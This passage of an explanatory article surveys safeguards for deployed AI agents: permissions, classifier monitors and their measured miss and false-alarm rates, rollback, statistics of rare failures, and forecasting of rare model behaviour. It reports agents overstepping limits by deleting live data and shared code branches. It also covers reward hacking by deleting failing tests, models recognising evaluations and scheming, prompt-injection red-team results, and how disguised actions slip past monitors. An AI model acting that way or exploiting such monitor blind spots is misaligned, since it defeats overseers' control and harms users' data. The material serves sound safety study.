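# Safeguards for deployed AI agents and the limits of monitoring and fixing them after release

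## What protects a deployed agent, and what fixing it after release involves

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to tools. It chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. Developers cannot foresee all of an agent's mistakes, so they watch agents at work and repair what goes wrong, but some mistakes take effect before anyone has looked at them. Deployment means putting an agent to real work, for customers or inside the developer's own company (internal deployment). A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, notice, stop or undo an agent's harmful behaviour, and a correction is any change people make in response to a failure they have observed. Whether watching and correcting is enough depends on the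 kind of failure, how soon someone sees it and what it has damaged by then.

### From chatbot to agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes the task or needs a person. The agent does not follow a script written in advance.

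In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a furniture retailer tells her coding agent, "The nightly sales report takes an hour. Clean up the old orders so it runs faster." The agent reads the report's code, sees that it searches a table of four million orders, looks up which customers have bought nothing for two years, and deletes their orders from the company's live database. The report now runs in six minutes, but the finance department still needed those orders for warranty claims.

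A chatbot could have produced the same deletion command, but the engineer would then have had to run it herself, giving her a chance to question what "old" meant. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in a sealed-off chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. They attribute the difference to three properties. An agent has delegated authority, here the engineer's own database rights. It keeps state, so a wrong guess about "old" at the third step still determines what it deletes at the ninth. It also reads web pages, tickets and emails in which a stranger may have planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

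The model reaches the database through the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment (the files and systems within reach) separately. Under either definition, much of what an agent can do depends on choices outside the model. This matters for repair because the retailer can change its own harness but can't retrain a model it rents from someone else.

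The example is plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's own coding agent, describes incidents from an internal log in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its data) on a production database, the live one a business depends on. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for instance by taking a live database for a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic uses "misaligned" only for the last case, but many researchers use it for any behaviour that nobody asked for and that goes against what the developer or user intended, which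 includes the overeager deletion.

### The safeguards an action meets

The first safeguard is training, which happens long before the retailer installs the agent. Anthropic puts its model in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. A model with that habit might have asked, "Old by what measure?" But an agent that stops at every doubt loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Training can also teach a model reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend, such as deleting a failing software test instead of fixing the fault.

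The next safeguard is testing before release, which developers mostly do in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tests cannot cover real use. The same model may behave differently on the same input, and real users and surrounding software vary in ways that no laboratory reproduces. Some models also detect when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result. The retailer's agent could pass every test on a mock database because the test setup does not include a finance department.

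Permissions limit what a deployed agent can do. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Natanzi and Tang recommend such fixed rules wherever a rule can express the danger, because they hold even when the model reasons badly. With a read-only database account, the engineer's agent could have planned its changes but not made them. She gave it an account with write access because she wanted it to change things.

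Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines permissions with monitoring, which means collecting and checking information about what an agent does, during or after its work. In automatic mode, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control (software that stores earlier versions of code) lets a person review and reverse them. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that judges the action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse cannot affect its decision. It first makes a fast check that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders any flagged action more slowly, with written-out reasoning.

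A monitor's miss rate is the share of real failures it doesn't flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The slower of the two passes removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

Other monitors review the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, after the work is done. This can reveal patterns that no single step shows. OpenAI uses such a monitor on its internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter lag could eventually allow checks before actions take place. Until then, the monitor has a detection delay, the time between the first sign of a failure and when someone who can act learns of it. For the retailer, a check before the command runs would prevent the loss of the orders, rather than leaving it to search for backups afterwards.

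Nearly every command used to need human approval. In August 2026, Claude Code began letting the classifier decide by default in new sessions on several subscription plans, partly because users had got into the habit of clicking "approve", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A person steps in when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People can also approve a whole plan before work begins, and the engineer might well have noticed the line about inactive customers at that stage. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

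The last step is rollback, the return to an earlier state. How much it can repair depends on what the agent did. On a scale of harm from 0 to 10 that Anthropic used to grade sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The retailer's agent edited the report's code and deleted the orders in the same half hour, but only the code had a built-in way to undo changes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a study of incident response for agents, adds that side effects accumulate across steps and tools, which makes rollback harder. If the deletion also triggered an automatic email telling customers that their warranty had lapsed, restoring a backup would recover the orders but not retract the emails.

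Rollback can also apply to the agent's work in the middle of a task. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and reran them from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only tried again. Rewinding a line of reasoning is easy, provided that nothing irreversible happened in the steps being rewound.

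### Kinds of correction

Once a failure is discovered, the people responsible for the agent can correct it in several ways. The main ones differ in how deeply they change the system and how long they take.

| Correction | What it changes | How fast it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | The text that tells the agent how to behave, such as "never delete customer records" | From the next run |
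| New filter | A check on what the agent reads, writes or does | Once someone has built it and made sure that it lets ordinary work through |
| Narrower permissions | What the agent can reach, whatever it attempts | Almost at once, for whoever controls the account |
| Retraining | The model's own tendencies | Slowly: it takes examples, a training run and fresh tests |
| Rollback | The version of the model or harness in use | Quickly, if an earlier version still exists and other software still works with it |
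| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the system at all | As fast as people decide |

Quick fixes tend to be shallow. A new instruction works only as far as the model follows it. Narrower permissions work whether or not the model follows instructions, but they prevent useful work that needed the wider ones, and they protect only the company that narrowed them. Retraining can reach every customer of the model. If an agent keeps memories between sessions, a false belief may survive a change of instructions, and Natanzi and Tang note that some incidents require people to delete or quarantine the memory itself.

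*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave an early account of how developers can respond to problems with a model after release. The measures it describes range from blocking individual users, through limiting how often and for what purposes people may use a model, to shutting it down. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) counts blocking users among the fastest of these measures and full removal as the last resort. Removal can still be quick. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days. *Deployment corrections* cautions that few businesses depended on either model yet, and raises the concern that companies will hesitate longer once a model runs inside other people's products. These measures also require the developer to control access to the model,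 because nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are already on other people's computers.

Some corrections can trigger automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures happen faster than people can respond, but they also want manual triggers for problems that no threshold covers.

### The repair cycle

Repair begins when somebody notices the damage. At the retailer, the agent deletes the orders on Monday. The first sign is that night's sales report, which is a third shorter than usual. On Thursday, a finance clerk can't find an order and calls the database administrator. The detection delay is nearly three days.

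The administrator should revoke the agent's write access to the database first, even before she knows what happened. O'Brien and colleagues call this containment and distinguish it from remediation, which addresses the incident's underlying cause. Containment sometimes fails outright. If a model has given someone the design of a dangerous pathogen and that person has circulated it, closing the account won't retrieve the design, though it may prevent a second case.

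The next step is diagnosis. The agent's trajectory is more useful for this than the damage, because all four of Anthropic's reasons for a dangerous action would leave the same gap in the orders table. The record of what the agent read and which commands it issued may show that it took "old orders" to mean "orders of inactive customers", that it believed it was working on a test copy, or that a support ticket contained planted instructions. Each cause needs a different fix. Natanzi and Tang therefore want logs to include the retrieved documents, the details of each tool call, the user's approvals and the model version, as well as the conversation.

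The system that Xiao and colleagues built automates much of the process of fixing an agent after an incident. After each step, the agent checks whether its last action caused an incident that a developer has described in advance. If so, it contains the damage, restores a safe state, abandons the task and writes a new rule for checking future plans. In one example, the agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. Because the rule is broader than the incident, it will also block variants of the mistake and presumably some harmless copying.

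A fix has to be tested both on the failures it is meant to correct and on the cases the safeguard already handled. One method is incident replay, in which engineers rerun a past failure with the new safeguards in place to see whether they catch it. Replay alone cannot show that the fix works on anything else. Anthropic went further with its classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it using the attacks that Apollo shared. Apollo then tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

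The last step is to restore service. O'Brien and colleagues set a very high bar for bringing back a model found capable of catastrophic failure, and accept that some models will not return. Service can also be restored in part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and took the episode as support for learning from deployment, a policy that is still disputed.

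### Five conditions

For a given agent and a given kind of failure, repair after release would be enough if all of the following held:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. They notice it in time.
3. They can contain the harm or undo it.
4. They find the cause and remove it.
5. The repair also holds in new situations.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because some failures leave no visible sign. If the agent had deleted only orders that nobody ever looked up, the retailer would have kept trusting it with the database.

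How quickly a harm must be caught depends on how long it stays reversible. The second condition is met when *D* + *R* is smaller than *W*, where *D* is the detection delay, *R* is the time it takes to respond once someone knows, and *W* is the time, counted from the first sign, during which the harm can still be reversed. If the retailer keeps backups for a week, a three-day delay leaves time to recover the orders. For the warranty emails, *W* is practically zero, so a monitor that reads trajectories afterwards is too late, and only a safeguard that acts before the action can help.

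The fourth and fifth conditions concern the next failure. Removing the agent's write access stops it from deleting anything in this database but doesn't fix whatever led it to interpret "old" as it did. If the retailer instead tells the agent never to delete orders, the agent may obey and still delete the folder of scanned receipts a month later, when asked to tidy up the company's cloud storage.

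## Calculations: how much a record of past behaviour can prove

Suppose the retailer corrects its agent, and the agent then completes 300 tasks without deleting anything it should have kept. An agent that ruins one task in 100 on average would have about a 5% chance of producing the same clean record. Simple probability theory gives the lowest failure rate that a clean record can rule out, and that rate is often disappointingly high for an agent that works at scale.

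### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the probability of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

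Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean test tasks, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer can't tell from 10,000 tests whether it is zero or 300. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean test tasks.

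A short record of good behaviour proves little about how often an agent will fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act alone once a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Ten straight approvals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 straight approvals, and even at that rate, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. The paper also identifies a problem that a longer record doesn't solve. If the reviewer catches the bad actions and each rejection resets the count to zero, a run of approvals is partly evidence about the reviewer, while the operator needs to know how often the agent will fail without one.

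The bound also depends on the tests resembling the work. If a developer generates 10,000 test tasks from 50 templates, the tasks may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, which would put the bound near 6%.

A change of users can have a similar effect. If 100 of the 10,000 test tasks involved a live database, the bound for database tasks alone is 3%. This is the relevant figure for new customers who use the agent only for those tasks, and it is a hundred times higher than the bound for all the test tasks, even though the agent has not changed. For a new tool there is no bound, because none of the test tasks used it. Replacing the model also resets the count, because the clean record belongs to the old model and is at best a reason for optimism about the new one. Strictly speaking, every correction that changes how the agent behaves resets the count too.

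### What testing cannot establish

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. An observer who knows nothing else about it should put the probability of a further failure-free time *t* at

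*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten.

Other knowledge can raise these odds, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. In one example, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they put that chance at about 46% before the test began. A developer's good reputation also adds little. If a method has produced *n* sound products out of *n*, the same style of reasoning gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being sound, so after five successes there is still a one in seven chance that the sixth product falls short.

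In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long engineers would have to test a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Agents fit this exception poorly, because a realistic task can take minutes or hours, and somebody then has to judge whether the agent did it properly.

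The more tasks a coding agent does, the closer its required reliability comes to that of a flight computer, although nobody holds it to that standard. If a company's agent does a million tasks a day and the company will accept one irreversible disaster a year, the agent needs a disaster rate below about 2.7 per billion tasks. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes roughly 1.1 billion tasks without a disaster, or three years of the agent's entire workload, and developers replace their models much sooner than that.

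Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar curve for an experimental program down to the aviation requirement, and calculated that the last bug engineers would have to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

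Most models of this kind assume every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that engineers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Some large systems eventually reach a plateau, where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew the switches were this reliable only from operating very many of them. This is a reasonable argument for learning from deployment when failures are tolerable, but it doesn't help with a failure that must not happen even once.

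For such failures, they recommend simple designs, small changes to designs that already have a record, and safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the system they watch. They also suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate safety mechanisms. Butler and Finelli are more pessimistic. They see a choice between lowering the requirement to a level that tests can confirm and giving up on measurement, and they like neither option.

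The retailer can easily follow the advice about surroundings by giving the agent a read-only database account. The safety of the orders then depends on the database's access control, which is far simpler than a language model and has a much longer track record.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Monitoring relaxes the requirement on the agent, since a company can live with failures that it catches in time. But the rarity of serious failures makes monitoring harder too. Suppose an agent takes a million actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. (These rates are invented; controlled tests supply measured ones.)

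| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 990,000 |

The monitor catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs two minutes to judge each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes over 330 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. With fewer reviewers, the queue grows and harmful actions take longer to detect. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without much thought.

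Lowering the miss rate hardly affects this ratio. A monitor that caught every harmful action but had the same false-alarm rate would produce 10 real alarms instead of nine. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm only makes the agent look for another way to do the job, as a block in Claude Code's automatic mode usually does, 10,000 false alarms waste some computing time and prevent some harmless work. If each one sends a message to an engineer, the system is unusable. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per task. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless task of 50 actions has about a 39% chance of triggering at least one.

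### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A second monitor can catch harmful actions that the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Independence means that a miss by the first monitor makes a miss by the second no more or less likely. If they miss exactly the same actions, both still miss 10% and the second monitor adds nothing.

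Two monitors can share misses even when neither was built from the other. Take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 900 are plain and 100 look like routine work. Each monitor misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones, so it misses 18 + 82 = 100 actions, or 10% overall. Assume that within each group their errors are independent. The number of actions that both miss is then

900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 0.4 + 67.2 ≈ 68

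The naive calculation predicted 10. At ten harmful actions a day, the second monitor catches about one extra every three days. If the company investigates whatever either monitor flags, and the false alarms don't overlap much, the second monitor also adds nearly 10,000 false alarms a day.

The same mechanism appears in older software. Aircraft engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote several versions of a program and the system took a vote between their outputs, the versions would rarely fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this was too optimistic because some inputs are hard, and a failure by one version is evidence that the input is hard and that the others are more likely to fail on it too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs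 on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that using diverse versions can make a system somewhat more reliable than a single version.

Butler and Finelli saw no practical way to measure the overlap for flight software, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Language-model monitors fail often enough that developers can measure it directly. They can run both monitors on the same harmful actions and count how many both miss, as long as these include disguised actions like those they expect in use.

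Two monitors are most likely to miss the same problems when they are built on the same language model or read the same part of the record. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper that uses a caregiver robot as its example, accounts for correlated failures between layers that share a language model. Another layer in the architecture instead uses a mathematical model of the robot's motion, which makes the chance of a joint failure easier to estimate. A fixed permission rule can serve a similar purpose for a coding agent.

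### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three treats every test as a plain pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Given the same question many times, a model that nearly always refuses may still answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method, most of whose developers worked at Anthropic, has five steps:

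1. Collect questions of the kind that the model will meet in use, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. Estimate each question's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that on this scale the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity.
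4. Fit a line through the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to the size of the planned deployment and read off the score of the worst question to expect there.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tenth-worst of 1,000 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the worst has 10⁻³, with the others between them on a straight line on the method's scale. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 5 to 3 as the questions become ten times rarer, so it is multiplied by 0.6. Extending the line multiplies it by 0.6 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity, which gives 1.8 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1.08 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of 1.6% and 8%. So a model that never failed when asked each of the 1,000 test questions once may, in a deployment a hundred times larger, receive a question that will probably elicit the failure for anyone who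 tries it a dozen times.

The risk can also come from many questions that are each almost safe. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the rest must have been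 off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relies on a single forecast could be badly misled.

The team also forecast whether any developer instruction would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. On a probability scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 on questions where the small test had found no instruction that produced the misaligned choice. The questions were synthetic, and the researchers warn that a model's choice from a list may not match what it does in open-ended work. The experiments also did not measure elicitation probabilities for agent failures that build up over many tool calls.

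The forecasts assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, and the largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecasts can fail. If a dangerous kind of question appears once in a hundred million, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test then come from the wrong population. Even if the test includes every kind of question, the forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than linearly. When they applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

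One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The result is promising, but it comes from a game, and the trained model can still face a kind of input that nobody thought to include.

Another method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for how that version differs from the original. With 500 samples it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, but only for one question at a time, so someone has to choose the questions. Searching directly for inputs that cause failures can uncover severe failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026)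 points out that this doesn't show how often those failures will occur in use.

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead take old conversations, stripped of identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. This keeps the questions realistic and gives the model few clues that it is being tested. They used about 1.3 million conversations and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time. The method is much better suited to common misbehaviour than to rare disasters. By the rule of three, if a replay of 100,000 conversations shows no failures,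 the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000.

### Whether a finite list of fixes can be enough

Forecasting helps a developer decide whether to expect more failures. Repair after release also depends on those failures being similar enough for a manageable set of fixes to cover them. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that no finite list of fixes covers open-ended use, but that a list can cover enough of a fixed, bounded deployment, such as contract review with set document types, users and standards.

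The proof of the negative claim assumes most of its conclusion. It supposes an endless sequence of failures in which no finite list that covers the earlier ones also covers the next, so any finite list must miss something. The proof doesn't establish that real use produces such a sequence, although this is plausible for a general-purpose agent. It also concerns only the worst case. The failures that the list misses could be so rare, even taken together, that no customer ever meets one.

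The positive claim rests on stronger assumptions. A bounded deployment must have a finite number *C* of failure types, or one that effectively stops growing. Each fix must remove one type completely. And the *m* most common types must account for a share ln *m* / ln *C* of all failures at the difficult decisions where errors concentrate. To reduce the error rate at those decisions from *e* to *ε*, it is then enough to have

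*m* ≥ *C*^(1 − *ε*/*e*)

fixes, rounded up. With 17 failure types, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% takes 10 fixes.

Under the formula, long tasks require more fixes. At a 2% error rate, an agent that faces 50 difficult decisions gets all of them right only about 36% of the time. To raise this to 95%, it needs an error rate of about 0.1% per decision, which would require all 17 fixes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say that nobody has tested their framework on agents or on long sequences of tool use, where new failure types may appear faster.

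Arbuzov and colleagues' evidence that failures repeat comes mostly from benchmarks. One catalogue sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and in a set of coding problems two error types account for 86% of failures. This is weaker support than it looks, because one of the two types is Python's AssertionError, which in a coding test usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers can have many causes, and no single fix removes them all. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that the number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide the errors.

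Some fixes do eliminate the failures they target, as the argument requires. Letting a model run Python for its arithmetic raised its score on a set of hard sums from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misreading the problems. Software that restricts a model's output to a valid format eliminates formatting errors. These successes support targeted repair of failures that engineers can define precisely, but misjudging what an engineer meant by "old orders" is not such a failure.

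Finding the remaining failure types may require observing many more failures. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. On their cautious estimate of the rate, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. These multipliers are only illustrations, because the estimate is based on the final sizes of a few catalogues, without a record of how any of them grew. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in ordinary software, where the common faults appeared early and the rest took far longer to find.

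The list also applies only while the deployment stays the same. A change in the users, the documents, the rules or the length of the work can introduce new types of failure. The formula ranks failures by how often they happen, not by the damage they do. At the retailer, badly formatted reports would probably rank near the top and the loss of the order history near the bottom.

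## Controlled tests of detection

The calculations above used an invented miss rate of 10% and an invented false-alarm rate of 1%. To measure a real monitor's rates, testers give it actions already labelled harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. A monitor that misses 5 of 50 harmful commands and flags 20 of 2,000 harmless ones has the same rates as the invented ones.

Labelled examples of harmless actions are plentiful, because testers can take a day's ordinary work and assume that almost all of it was fine. Harmful examples are harder to find. They come either from real incidents, which are scarce, or from testers who make them up. Made-up failures can make a monitor look better than it is, because someone writing a dangerous command tends to write one that looks dangerous, such as sending a password file to an unknown website. The retailer's agent ran an ordinary deletion command,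 which did harm only because the finance department still needed the orders. Made-up failures can also be unusually hard to detect if the people writing them are trying to beat the monitor.

### Error rates of Claude Code's automatic checks

Anthropic's 2026 engineering account of Claude Code's automatic mode reports error rates for real and synthetic cases. The real harmful cases were 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The synthetic cases were 1,000 attempts to send data outside the company, many of them disguised. To measure false alarms, Anthropic used 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work.

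| Test set | Error measured | After the fast first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 everyday actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier missed real failures three times as often as synthetic ones. It missed 17% of 52 real failures, or about nine, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 30%. The gap is still too wide to be due to chance, since the synthetic figure is accurate to within a percentage point or two. Some of the gap may come from the type of failure, because a command that posts passwords to a strange website is suspicious whatever the user asked for. The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", may still be slightly too low, because Anthropic used the same overeager actions to tune the first pass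 and to choose which parts of the record the classifier reads.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, it sometimes took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A variant that received only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

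At the earlier rate of ten harmful actions in a million, these error rates would produce about eight real alarms and 4,000 false ones. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

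This is good evidence that a classifier does better than people who approve actions out of habit. It is weaker evidence about careful review, because the testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose. The test also favoured the classifier by using clearly dangerous commands, since its main weakness is judging whether an action is permitted. Anthropic concedes in its engineering account that automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

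In Apollo Research's adversarial tests of the classifier, the miss rate across all synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. These figures include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so they probably overstate the improvement on new attacks. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

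Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in automatic mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without automatic mode, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent. The test is more informative about the equivalent safeguard in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without the safeguard and 5.8% with it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that safeguard, which could change the result.

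### Models that recognise a test

A controlled test predicts little if the agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished trajectory came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with tests for reward hacking and for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

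| Measure | Real conversations (about 300,000) | Scheming tests (about 10,000) | Reward-hacking tests (about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

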